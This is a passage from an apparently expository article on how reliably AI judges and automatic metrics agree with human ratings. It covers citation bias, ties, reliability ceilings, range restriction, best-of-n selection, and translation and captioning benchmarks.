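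5. The last requires a tie whenever both answers reach the same correct conclusion, even if one supports it better.

The table shows how often each judge picked the better answer. When they didn't, they almost always declared a tie rather than picking the worse answer. The last column is for a two-step method described below.

| Judge | Plain | Warning | Ignore citations | Correctness first | Tie required | Two steps |
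|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 91% | 71.5% | 11% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 96.5% | 82.5% | 79% | 15% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 97.5% | 89.5% | 90% | 25.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 99.5% | 97% | 43% | 52% | 96.5% |

The strictest prompt orders a tie for exactly these pairs, so GPT-5.5's drop to 2% mostly shows that it follows instructions. Zhao and colleagues treat this prompt as a stress test. The "correctness first" column is more informative, because that prompt explicitly allows the judge to prefer the better-supported answer. GPT-5.5 still preferred that answer, but Claude called a tie in 28.5% of its comparisons and Gemma in 57%.

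Most of these ties were on pairs that people had not tied. Under the "correctness first" prompt, Claude tied 42 of the 100 pairs and DeepSeek tied 33, but people had tied only five of the pairs in each set. People tied nine pairs in total, so picking 42 pairs at random would have found about four of them. The ties also depended on the order of the answers. Claude's 28.5% tie rate is 57 ties in 200 comparisons, so if a pair counts as tied when either order produced a tie, Claude tied 15 pairs in both orders and 27 in only one.

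On borderline pairs, by contrast, the same prompt led the three commercial judges to call a tie at least 98% of the time, much as people did. A judge's overall tie rate would mix these reasonable ties with the harmful ones. Telling them apart requires human labels that show which pairs differ in quality.

### How strict a prompt needs to be

The results suggest that a simple warning, the mildest correction, may be enough. On borderline pairs, GPT-5.5 chose the slightly worse answer with citations in half of its comparisons under the plain prompt, and the other two commercial judges did so in 10% and 24.5%. The warning reduced all three rates to zero, and the judges still picked the better answer in at least 96.5% of comparisons with a moderate gap. Stricter prompts only added ties. But Zhao and colleagues give no results for the warning on equivalent pairs, where the bias was strongest, so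 a developer would need to test it there too.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter more than its overall strictness, and the deciding factor is whether the prompt lets the quality of the reasoning break a tie. The researchers repeated the test on 50 pairs of answers to financial questions from FinQA, in which the weaker answer skips a step in the arithmetic. Under the "correctness first" prompt, Claude still picked the better answer 94% of the time, even though it had lost much of its ability to separate the general knowledge pairs under the same prompt. DeepSeek fell to 46%. Claude scored 91% with a reworded prompt that had the same meaning, but a version that required a tie whenever the final answers matched produced a tie on every pair.

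The two-step method, TRACE, keeps that information while hiding the citations. In the first step, the judge summarises both answers in fixed fields, such as the conclusion, the supporting facts, the links between them and any missing support. In the second, it compares the summaries without seeing the original answers. With TRACE, the judge called every equivalent pair a tie and picked the better answer in at least 96.5% of the comparisons with a moderate gap. TRACE costs five to six times as much as a single judgement. Zhao and colleagues point out that much of the judging may already happen in the first step, because the judge has to note what support is missing.

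Claude gets a perfect score with TRACE by picking the plain answer every time, but its three-way agreement with the two human raters is 91% because it picks a winner in the nine pairs they both rated as ties. A measure that counts only how often a judge finds the better answer favours judges that never call a tie.

Extra ties and false preferences both affect rankings. Zhao and colleagues had the judges compare two versions of a question-answering system, identical except that one displayed citations. They used 200 questions and showed each pair of answers in both orders, for 400 verdicts per judge. The Elo gaps in the table are calculated from their counts under the plain prompt.

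| Judge | Citations win | Tie | Plain version wins | Gap without ties | Gap with half wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 371 | 29 | 0 | infinite | 570 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 147 | 253 | 0 | infinite | 134 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 4 | 395 | 1 | 241 | 3 |

DeepSeek correctly judged the two versions equal in nearly every comparison. Dropping ties leaves only five of the 400 verdicts and puts the versions 241 points apart, while counting each tie as half a win puts them 3 points apart. Davidson's model fitted to this pair alone would also give a gap of 241 points, though its very large tie parameter would warn readers that most comparisons were ties. Counting ties as half wins works better here because the ties are correct. On the pairs with a moderate gap, where many ties were mistakes, it would make a clearly better system look only slightly better. Publishing the counts of wins,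 ties and losses lets readers see which situation applies.

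## Working out the highest agreement the human labels allow

Raters make mistakes and apply standards unevenly, so even a judge that scored every output at its true quality would not correlate perfectly with their ratings. The agreement limit is the highest correlation any judge could reach given this noise. A correlation of 0.60 is close to the best possible if the limit is 0.65, but well below the best possible if the limit is 0.95.

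### From reliability to the limit

Classical test theory, the statistics behind much exam scoring, treats each rating as a true score plus a random error. The true score is the average rating an output would get from an endless supply of similar raters. Reliability, R, is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from true scores:

R = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the covariance between ratings and true scores equals the true variance. For a judge that reports the true scores exactly, the correlation is therefore

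limit = true variance / √(true variance × rating variance) = √R

A reliability of 0.8 gives a limit of 0.89. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) checked the formula on simulated essay marks from 0 to 10. At the highest noise level, the formula predicted a limit of 0.81, and a perfect scorer's correlation with the noisy marks was 0.80.

Judges can be noisy too. A judge that samples its answers may give a summary 4 on one run and 5 on the next. The general formula includes both kinds of noise:

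observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_human × R_judge)

If the true correlation is 0.9, the human reliability is 0.8 and the judge's reliability is 0.9, the observed correlation is 0.76. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) estimates a model's reliability by training it several times and comparing the predictions. For an AI judge, running the same prompt twice serves a similar purpose, and averaging many runs removes most of the noise between them.

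Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities estimates the true correlation, but only if the reliabilities describe the same scores as the correlation. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) corrects a correlation of 0.498 to 0.68 using the full-data reliabilities, 0.795 and 0.676. The lower reliabilities of half the data would have given 0.86, and the paper acknowledges that some of its other corrections used half-data reliabilities.

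The correction can change which quality a judge seems to assess best. Narayanan calculates limits of 0.85 for relevance and 0.98 for consistency from the reliabilities of SummEval's expert panel. Before correction, the largest judge's correlation was slightly higher for consistency (0.61) than for relevance (0.59). After correction, it is 0.62 for consistency and 0.70 for relevance. Both limits may be too high, because the experts saw one another's scores before their second round. Uto warns that averaging does not remove errors that raters share.

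### Adding raters

Averaging k raters leaves the true variance unchanged and divides the error variance by k. If R₁ is the reliability of a single rater, which is also the expected correlation between two raters, the reliability of the average is

R_k = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. The table shows the agreement limit, √R_k, for different panels.

| Reliability of one rater | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 16 raters |
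|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Researchers also use the formula to work out how many raters they need. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how to represent meaning, estimates that reaching a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item when people judge items out of context and 25 to 29 when they judge them in context.

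A common way to estimate reliability is to split the raters into two random halves, correlate the halves' averages and apply the formula with k = 2. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) did this with workers' ratings averaged by occupation. The halves correlated at only 0.049, which gives a reliability of 0.093 and a limit of about 0.30. An AI judge whose scores correlated at 0.25 with these labels would therefore be doing well.

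The estimated limit is uncertain. The paper's interval for the correlation between halves runs from 0.010 to 0.087, which corresponds to limits of 0.14 to 0.40. The limit also depends heavily on the level of averaging. Grouping the ratings into broader families raised the reliability to 0.73 and the limit to 0.85.

### When the outputs are alike

Reliability depends on the outputs as well as the raters. Suppose ratings of a mixed batch of summaries have a variance of 1, with 0.8 from true scores and 0.2 from rater error. The reliability is 0.8. In a batch of similar summaries, the variance of the ratings drops to 0.25. If rater error is still 0.2, only 0.05 comes from true scores, so the reliability is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. The limit on agreement, which is the square root of reliability, falls from 0.89 to 0.45 even though the same raters are just as careful.

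That calculation often overstates the loss near the top of a scale, because rater error tends to shrink there. Pieper and Voran (2026) explain why this happens with audio and video ratings in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*. They assume that the average of many votes equals a clip's true quality. If that quality is exactly 5 on a 5-point scale, every rater must give the clip a 5, because no vote above 5 could balance a 4. Disagreement is still limited just below the top, because the variance of individual ratings for a clip of true quality m can be at most (m − 1)(5 − m), which is 4 in the middle of the scale but only 0.76 at 4.8.

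If rater error in the batch of similar summaries falls by half, to 0.1, the reliability is 0.6 and the limit is 0.77. If error falls to a quarter of its original value, as the variance of the ratings did, the limit stays at 0.89. A researcher therefore needs to measure rater error on the good outputs instead of assuming it matches the error on a mixed batch.

A high limit doesn't prove that the ratings distinguish between good outputs. If three raters all gave the ninety 5s and ten 4s of the earlier example, the measured error would be zero and the limit would be 1. Yet the judge that also ranks the 5s correctly would get only 0.52. The true score in these formulas is the expected rating, so the limit doesn't account for differences in quality that the scale can't record.

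### Estimating the limit from individual ratings

Many reliability coefficients assume that every item has the same number of ratings and the same amount of rater error. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, proposes an estimate of the limit that doesn't:

1. Average the ratings for each item and calculate the variance of these averages across items, V.
2. For each item, divide the variance of its individual ratings by the number of ratings. This is the noise in that item's average.
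3. Average the noise over all items to get E.
4. Calculate ρ-Perfect = √((V − E) / V).

Suppose three people rate each of 100 good summaries. The summaries' average ratings have a variance of 0.25, and the three ratings of each summary have an average variance of 0.30. Then E is 0.10, and ρ-Perfect is √0.6, or 0.77. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

The square of ρ-Perfect should equal the correlation between two similar panels rating the same items. To test this, Cumlin split the raters in each of four datasets into two groups, calculated ρ-Perfect from one group and compared its square with the actual correlation between the groups.

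| Dataset | Predicted correlation | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BVCC (speech quality) | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| MovieLens (films) | 0.734 | 0.728 |
| MERP (emotional intensity of music) | 0.499 | 0.502 |
| SOMOS (speech quality) | 0.258 | 0.297 |

On MovieLens, where the number of ratings per film ranges from 5 to 583, a standard reliability coefficient gave 0.898, far above the actual value of 0.728.

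Some datasets include only an average for each item, so step 2 is impossible. Pieper and Voran derive essentially the same limit and suggest two substitutes for the missing variance. One is to use the variance from similar tests, and the other is to use a binomial model, which treats a rating from 1 to 5 as 1 plus the number of heads in four tosses of a weighted coin. In 18 tests, the binomial model's limits agreed very well with those calculated from the individual votes. If three-person averages have a mean of 4.5 and a variance of 0.25, the model gives a limit of about 0.67. This is lower than the 0.77 in the example above because the model implies more disagreement than those three raters showed.

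Cumlin also shows that the limit falls when quality is uniformly high. DNSMOS Pro, an automatic metric for speech quality, had a correlation of 0.87 with human ratings of 2,500 clips, and the limit was 0.95. On clean clips alone, the correlation fell to 0.62 and the limit to 0.82. Noisier labels explain only part of the drop in correlation, since the metric reached 92% of the limit on all clips but 76% on clean ones. Cumlin suggests that the metric may need improvement on clean speech.

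Range restriction could account for the rest. If rater error is the same size on clean clips as on the others, the two limits imply that the standard deviation of true quality among clean clips is about 44% of its value in the full set. The range-restriction formula then predicts a correlation of 0.58 for a metric that is as accurate on clean clips as on the others. DNSMOS Pro did slightly better. Dividing by the limit corrects for the raters' errors but not for the metric's, which also matter more when the clips are similar in quality.

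### What one person would score

Researchers often treat the agreement between two people as the most a judge could achieve. Uto shows that it isn't an upper bound, because both people's ratings contain errors. A judge compared with a panel's average faces less noise. Three benchmarks follow from the same model:

| Comparison | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| One person with another | R₁ |
| One person with the average of a separate panel of k people | √(R₁ × R_k) |
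| A perfect judge with that average | √R_k |

For ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners with two raters per essay, the three benchmarks average 0.50, 0.58 and 0.82 across six traits. Uto measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses and is close to a correlation here. A neural scoring system reached 0.69 on a slightly different split of the data, which is better than one human rater would do but well below what a perfect scorer could reach.

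*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) uses fluency ratings of 140 speeches from about 80 trained people, enough raters to check the second formula directly. Two raters correlated at 0.39 on average, and one rater correlated with the consensus at 0.62, close to the 0.60 that the formula predicts. An automated scorer correlated with the consensus at 0.82 on 130 of the speeches, higher than 81% of the individual raters. The highest correlation the human labels allowed was 0.99.

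Comparing a judge's agreement with a large panel's average to the agreement between two people can greatly exaggerate the judge's advantage. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) asked 16 managers to rate AI advice on ten business scenarios from 1 to 5 for four qualities. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the AI judge, rated the same advice. Over the 40 pairs of scores, the Spearman correlation between the judge's ratings and the managers' averages was 0.715. The average correlation between two managers' ratings was only 0.158. Ozturk Birim and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with the experts' combined opinion more consistently than the experts agree with one another.

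Averaging 16 people removes most of the noise that kept the managers' correlations with one another so low. With R₁ = 0.158, the reliability of the panel is

R₁₆ = 16 × 0.158 / (1 + 15 × 0.158) = 0.75

One manager's expected correlation with such a panel is √(0.158 × 0.75), or about 0.34, and the limit is 0.87. These formulas are only approximate for Spearman's coefficient. The judge still looks better than a typical manager, but by a factor of about two instead of four and a half.

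The results for the four qualities are much less certain because each rests on ten scenarios.

| Quality | Spearman correlation | Judge's average | Managers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification quality | 0.915 | 3.30 | 4.45 |
| Constraint adherence | 0.898 | 3.20 | 4.66 |
| Agreement with the advice | 0.700 | 3.50 | 4.59 |
| Actionability | 0.530 | 4.10 | 4.61 |

Ozturk Birim and colleagues attribute the low correlation for actionability to near-maximum scores from both the judge and the managers. But the managers' average was even higher for constraint adherence, where the correlation was 0.898, so a ceiling effect in the human ratings can't fully explain the low correlation. The judge's scores were highest for actionability and may have varied less there. Chance could also explain the difference, because with ten scenarios the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.87 for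 actionability and from 0.62 to 0.98 for constraint adherence.

The judge's scores were also about a point lower than the managers' on average, a difference that correlation doesn't measure. Only 57.5% of the judge's scores fell within one point of the managers' average. A judge that gave everything 4.5 would probably have come that close more often, because it would be within a point of any average of 3.5 or more.

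### Whether translation metrics have matched human annotators

In translation, comparing judges with individual people has led to a dispute about whether metrics have reached human level. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) evaluated human annotators as if they were metrics. The best automatic metrics often ranked as high as the annotators or higher. Proietti and colleagues give several reasons not to conclude that metrics have reached human parity, and ask whether the field can still measure improvements reliably.

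Dilanni and Deutsch replied that the ranking depends on the statistic. They took the two further rounds of human annotation in WMT's 2023 data and scored them, along with the metrics, against the official human ratings. The table shows their results for English–German, with ranks among 34 entries.

| Statistic | Second-round annotators | Third-round annotators | Best metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP) | 0.568 (1st) | 0.548 (2nd) | 0.501 |
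| Pearson, all translations pooled | 0.656 (4th) | 0.722 (1st) | 0.695 |
| Tie-aware accuracy (acc_eq) | 0.586 (5th) | 0.577 (8th) | 0.604 |
| Pearson, averaged within source texts | 0.490 (9th) | 0.459 (15th) | 0.543 |

The third-round annotations rank first by PDP but fifteenth by acc_eq. On Chinese–English, human annotators again rank higher by PDP than by acc_eq, but a trained metric, XCOMET-Ensemble, ranks first by both.

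Dilanni and Deutsch assume that people are better raters than metrics and count PDP's ranking as evidence for PDP. Their result is therefore not independent evidence that people are better, but it does show that a claim of human parity based on acc_eq alone is weak.

A metric could outrank every annotator and still be far from perfect, because each round of annotation is as noisy as the ratings it is compared with. PDP is a Pearson correlation, so the two human results, about 0.56, estimate the reliability of one round. If the rounds are equally noisy and their errors are independent, a perfect metric would reach √0.56, or about 0.75. On English–German, the best metric would have to rise from 0.50 to 0.56 to match a human annotator and to 0.75 to reach the limit. There is no such simple formula for the limit on acc_eq.

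### When disagreement isn't noise

All these calculations treat disagreement among raters as random error around one correct value. Raters may also disagree because an item is ambiguous or because they have different but reasonable standards. Even reliable ratings can measure the wrong thing. The limit for SummEval's crowdworkers is about 0.91, so the largest judge's average correlation with them is still 0.04 after correcting for noise.

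In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that a single agreement figure can hide a judge's mistakes on clear cases, and recommend splitting items by how much people agree. One of their tests used MNLI, a dataset in which five people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, labelled each item 20 times. The table compares its most common label with the human majority.

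| Items | Share of data | Alpha among people | Alpha, judge and majority | Judge matches majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

Over the whole dataset, the judge seems to agree with people slightly more than they agree with one another. On items where people are unanimous, it agrees with them much less than they do with one another. Elangovan and colleagues explain the difference with a random labeller. If two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, a coin toss will match one of them, even though they don't match each other. Disputed items can therefore make even a useless judge appear to agree with people as well as another person would.

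The comparison on unanimous items is too harsh on the judge, however. People have an alpha of 1.00 there only because the researchers chose items on which they all agreed. A new person would also get some of them wrong. We can estimate how often by leaving out one of the five annotators at random. The other four are then unanimous on 63% of items (the 58% where all five agreed, plus a fifth of the 25% where one person dissented). The omitted annotator agrees with them on 58 of those 63, or 92%. The judge agrees with four unanimous people on about 88%, so the gap is four points. The same calculation for SNLI, a similar dataset, gives 91% for a person and 80% for the judge, a gap of 11 points.

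Saturated labels complicate this method. When SummEval's experts agree on a summary's consistency, they usually rate it 5, so a judge that always answers 5 would do best on the items where people seem most certain. Every group's results therefore need to show that judge's score beside the real judge's. For questions of taste, such as how readable a text is, Elangovan and colleagues recommend comparing the full distribution of human ratings with the judge's, instead of reducing each to one label.

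Adding raters doesn't recover information that the form of the question removes. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to ask whether a comment is toxic. A forced-choice question allows only "yes" or "no", while a response-set question lets raters select every answer they consider reasonable, including both.

Suppose people have to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a comment is toxic. For one comment, 20% of people think only "yes" is reasonable, 50% think only "no" is, and 30% accept both. If a third of those who accept both choose "yes", 30% of all the answers are "yes". For another comment, 30% of people think only "yes" is reasonable and 70% think only "no" is, so 30% of the answers are again "yes". Collecting more answers wouldn't distinguish the two comments, even though 50% of people consider "toxic"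 a reasonable label for the first and only 30% do for the second. A filter meant to block comments that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic should block the first but not the second.

Forcing raters to choose one label can change which judge looks better. For example, a test set might contain 100 comments, of which 20 are clearly toxic, 60 clearly harmless and 20 ambiguous. When raters have to choose, they label the ambiguous comments harmless. Judge A does the same but misses 8 of the clearly toxic comments. Judge B labels every clear case correctly but labels the ambiguous ones toxic. Against the forced choices, A scores 92% and B scores 80%. Against response sets, which accept either label for the ambiguous comments, A scores 92% and B scores 100%.

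Guerdan and colleagues model forced choices as the result of the answers each person would accept after careful thought, lapses of attention, and the way people choose when they accept more than one answer. Only the lapses are ordinary noise. The researchers had five commercial language models rate toxicity in Civil Comments. The judge selected by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one selected after allowing for all three factors. Civil Comments contains only forced choices, so the size of that gap depends on how one assumes people choose between two answers they find reasonable. Asking even a small sample of raters to mark every answer they find reasonable would replace that assumption with data.

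## Testing a judge on outputs that are all good

On a test set with a wide range of quality, a judge can raise its score by recognising that some prompts are harder than others and that some outputs are plainly bad. Neither skill helps a developer choose the better of two good answers to the same prompt. Four studies removed the easy comparisons in different ways, and agreement fell sharply each time. Range restriction would lower any judge's correlation on such data, so the fall alone doesn't prove that the judges are poor.

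### Agreement within a prompt

In best-of-n selection, a model writes several answers to one prompt, a judge scores them and a program keeps the highest-scoring one, so only the order of answers to the same prompt matters. A judge can also raise its correlation pooled over all prompts by recognising which prompts are hard, as the source-only sentinel showed in translation.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the difference between pooled and within-prompt correlation on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models of similar quality, and each answer had a judge's score from 0 to 100 and a reference score. The pooled correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets lowered the correlation to 0.27.

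The pooled figure is a weighted sum of the correlation between prompt averages and the correlation within prompts:

r = r_between × √(B_judge × B_ref) + r_within × √(W_judge × W_ref)

B is the share of score variance between prompts, and W is the share within them. In Landesberg's data, B was 74% for the judge and 81% for the reference scores, so the between-prompt weight is 0.77 and the within-prompt weight is 0.22. The within-prompt part contributes 0.22 × 0.27, or 0.06, to the pooled correlation, and the other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts get higher scores. With the same variance shares, a judge with no within-prompt correlation would still have a pooled correlation of 0.41, and one with a perfect within-prompt correlation would reach only 0.63.

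Landesberg also calculated how much the judge's choices improved the answers:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best pick − random pick)

Each term is an average reference score. If four answers score 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick averages 0.74. A judge that gives all four the same score does no better than a random pick, so its recovery is zero. Across the 5,000 prompts, recovery was 21%. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

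Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge used only about 20 different scores and tied 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, while the reference scores tied 16%. On pairs that neither tied, the judge chose the right answer 67.6% of the time.

These results probably don't measure agreement with people. Landesberg took the reference scores from an earlier benchmark without saying who or what had produced them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same benchmark, in which GPT-5 produced the reference scores and the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano was the judge. The 2026 paper names GPT-5 as its main judge, but GPT-5 had a recovery of 79.8% in a pilot on 40 prompts, so it is doubtful that the 21% reflects GPT-5's ability. The split between prompts and answers is arithmetic, so it holds regardless of who or what supplied the scores.

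The pattern also appeared with five other judges on 500 of the prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a pooled correlation of 0.47, a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 and a recovery rate of 24%. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 0.87, 0.70 and 69%. The gap between the two correlations was smaller on a set of mathematics problems where answers were either right or wrong (0.38 pooled and 0.30 within), because only 30% of the variance in correctness was between problems.

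Asking the judge to compare two answers directly recovered some of the lost information. On 7,000 pairs, this cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. The judge's direct choices were correct on 78.5% of the 3,662 pairs that were tied under separate scoring but not in the reference scores. Its accuracy rose from 66% on the smallest differences to 94% on the largest. But when Landesberg had judges compare all four answers to a prompt, recovery was lower than with separate scores. It fell from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 80% to 69% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. A developer therefore has to test the exact selection method that the product will use.

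### Detecting bad outputs and ranking the rest

Plainly bad outputs inflate agreement in a similar way. Landesberg's benchmark included a fifth answer to each prompt, which a model had written to be unhelpful. Including that answer in the analysis raised the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the other four.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, found a way to separate the two abilities exactly. They studied metrics that score how well a caption describes an image. In their test sets, between 24% and 88% of the human ratings are the lowest on the scale, mostly for captions that don't belong to the image. They used a version of Kendall's coefficient, τ_c, that adjusts for the number of rating levels:

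τ_c = 2(C − D) / (n²(m − 1)/m)

Here n is the number of ratings and m is the number of different values they take. Pairs that people tied don't count. Every other pair either contains one caption with the lowest rating or contains none, so τ_c is the sum of a detection term and a ranking term:

τ_c(all) = w_det × (2 × AUC − 1) + w_rank × τ_c(above lowest)

The AUC is the probability that the metric scores a randomly chosen caption with a higher rating above a randomly chosen one with the lowest. The weights depend only on the human ratings. If a share L of them is the lowest,

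w_det = 2L(1 − L) × m/(m − 1)

On the Polaris test set, which has 26,122 ratings on five levels, L is 0.237 and w_det is 0.45. The best metric was an AI judge built on the open model InternVL3.5, with an AUC of 0.967 and a τ_c of 0.605. Detection accounts for 0.42 (0.45 × 0.934) of that τ_c, or 70%. Among captions rated above the lowest level, the judge's τ_c was only about 0.33. Across six test sets, the detection share for the best metric ranged from 61% to 97%.

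Most metrics now detect the lowest-rated captions about equally well. On Polaris, nearly all of them had an AUC of 0.96 or 0.97, apart from the older ones that count matching words, but their τ_c on the remaining captions ranged from 0.20 to 0.33. Removing the lowest-rated captions can also reverse a comparison. On the three newest test sets, CLIP-S, which measures how well a caption matches the image, scored higher than the word-matching metric BLEU-1 over all captions but lower after the removal.

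The ratings in these data cluster at the bottom of the scale, but the same split works for a ceiling effect, with top-rated outputs as the tied group. For consistency in SummEval, 81.6% of summaries have a perfect average. Pairs of one perfect and one imperfect summary make up 2 × 0.816 × 0.184, or 30%, of all pairs, and pairs of two imperfect summaries make up at most 3.4%. So at least about 90% of the pairs whose average ratings differ test whether a judge can tell an imperfect summary from a perfect one, and none test whether it can rank the perfect ones.

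### Translations without major errors

Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, removed both kinds of easy comparison. They used MQM ratings from WMT's 2023 data and called a translation high-quality if it had no major errors and a total penalty below 5. For English–German, they calculated Spearman correlations between metric scores and these ratings across all translations pooled, within each source text, and within only the source texts where every system's translation was high-quality. For the first two, they drew random samples the same size as the third, so the drop in correlation doesn't come from having less data.

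| Metric | Pooled | Same source | Same source, all high-quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XXL (trained neural metric) | 0.716 | 0.481 | 0.326 |
| xCOMET-XL (smaller version) | 0.705 | 0.461 | 0.250 |
| GEMBA-MQM (AI judge using GPT-4) | 0.621 | 0.462 | 0.368 |
| COMET (older neural metric) | 0.584 | 0.461 | 0.202 |
| BLEU | 0.190 | 0.303 | 0.146 |

GEMBA-MQM was well behind the xCOMET metrics on the pooled data but ahead of them on the good translations. Some of that lead may come from its whole-number error scores, which often tie, as the human scores do. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that ties and the narrow range of scores contribute to the low correlations.

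They also tested whether metrics recognise error-free translations, which doesn't require ranking translations of nearly equal quality. A metric counted a translation as error-free if it scored it at least 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The last row below is calculated from the share of translations in which people found no errors, 25.4% for English–German and 50.8% for Hebrew–English.

| Metric | English–German precision / recall / F1 | Hebrew–English precision / recall / F1 |
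|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM | 52 / 70 / 60 | 71 / 65 / 68 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 58 / 59 / 58 | 74 / 54 / 62 |
| MetricX-23 | 70 / 33 / 45 | 80 / 16 / 27 |
| Constant judge (passes everything) | 25 / 100 / 41 | 51 / 100 / 67 |

On Hebrew–English, the best F1 score is only one point above that of a judge that passes every translation. F1 doesn't reflect a real difference here, because 71% of the translations that GEMBA-MQM passed were error-free, compared with 51% for the judge that passes everything. The fixed cut-off also penalizes metrics that rarely give scores near 1. Nine of the 15 metrics never passed an error-free translation, but they might have done better with a lower cut-off.

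GEMBA-MQM often found no errors in GPT-4's translations where people had marked some. Because it runs on GPT-4 itself, a developer who used it to choose among good translations might favour GPT-4's for the wrong reason.

### Models with nearly equal scores

System-level agreement falls in the same way when the systems are close in quality. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) examines automatic benchmarks that developers use to show that a new model is better than an old one. In AlpacaEval, for example, a judge compares each model's answers to 805 prompts with a reference model's, and the model's score is its win rate. Its makers defended it by citing its high correlation with Chatbot Arena's ratings, but that correlation was measured across models of very different ability.

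Xu and colleagues recalculated Kendall's coefficient using only pairs of models whose benchmark scores differed by less than a set margin. They chose a margin of 2 points for most benchmarks, about the size of improvement that recent papers report, and 0.5 for MT-Bench.

| Benchmark | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length | 0.869 | 0.196 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 0.319 |
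| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.207 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 0.076 |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.349 |

If we ignore ties, a coefficient of 0.869 means the benchmark orders about 93% of pairs as people do, and 0.196 means about 60%. A 2-point gain on the length-adjusted AlpacaEval is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer the new model.

The choice of reference model didn't explain the problem. If the reference beats two models on every prompt, both have a win rate of zero and the benchmark can't separate them. But when Xu and colleagues tried 20 reference models of varying strength, the average coefficient for pairs within 2 points stayed between −0.01 and 0.14.

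These pairs are close according to the benchmark, and people may still see a clear difference between the models. Xu and colleagues list enough data for another benchmark, WildBench, to compare the two ways of choosing close pairs. WildBench scores 21 models that also have Arena ratings, which gives 210 pairs. Only 11 of them are within 2 points on WildBench, and it orders eight of those correctly, for a coefficient of 0.455. The Arena gaps in these 11 pairs range from 8 to 52 points. Grouping all the pairs by their Arena gap gives a fuller picture:

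| Gap in Arena ratings | Pairs | Ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | not applicable |
| 1–20 points | 18 | 14 (78%) |
| 21–40 points | 28 | 22 (79%) |
| More than 40 points | 162 | 162 (100%) |

WildBench's overall coefficient is 0.90, but all ten of its errors are among the 46 pairs with gaps of 1 to 40 points. At a 40-point gap, people prefer the higher-rated model in about 56% of decisive votes. The 78% in the second row is uncertain. Its 95% interval is roughly 55% to 91% even if we treat the pairs as independent, and the Arena order of such close models may itself be wrong.

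A developer who sees a 2-point gain needs the grouping by benchmark score, because it shows how often gains of that size are real. Grouping by the gap in human ratings shows how large a real difference must be for the judge to detect it reliably.

### A poor judge or missing human signal

Low agreement between a judge and human raters on similar outputs may also mean that people can't tell the outputs apart. The highest agreement a judge can reach tends to be lower on such outputs, so its result should be compared with how well people agree with each other on the same outputs.

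The captioning data support this explanation for the best judges. Zhang and colleagues compared each rating above the lowest level with the average of the other people's ratings of the same caption. On Polaris, this comparison gave a human τ_c of 0.31, slightly below the 0.33 of the best AI judges. These judges therefore predicted a person's rating at least as well as other people did, even though 0.33 looks low. The explanation doesn't hold for most of the metrics, since 22 of 31 were significantly below the human figure.

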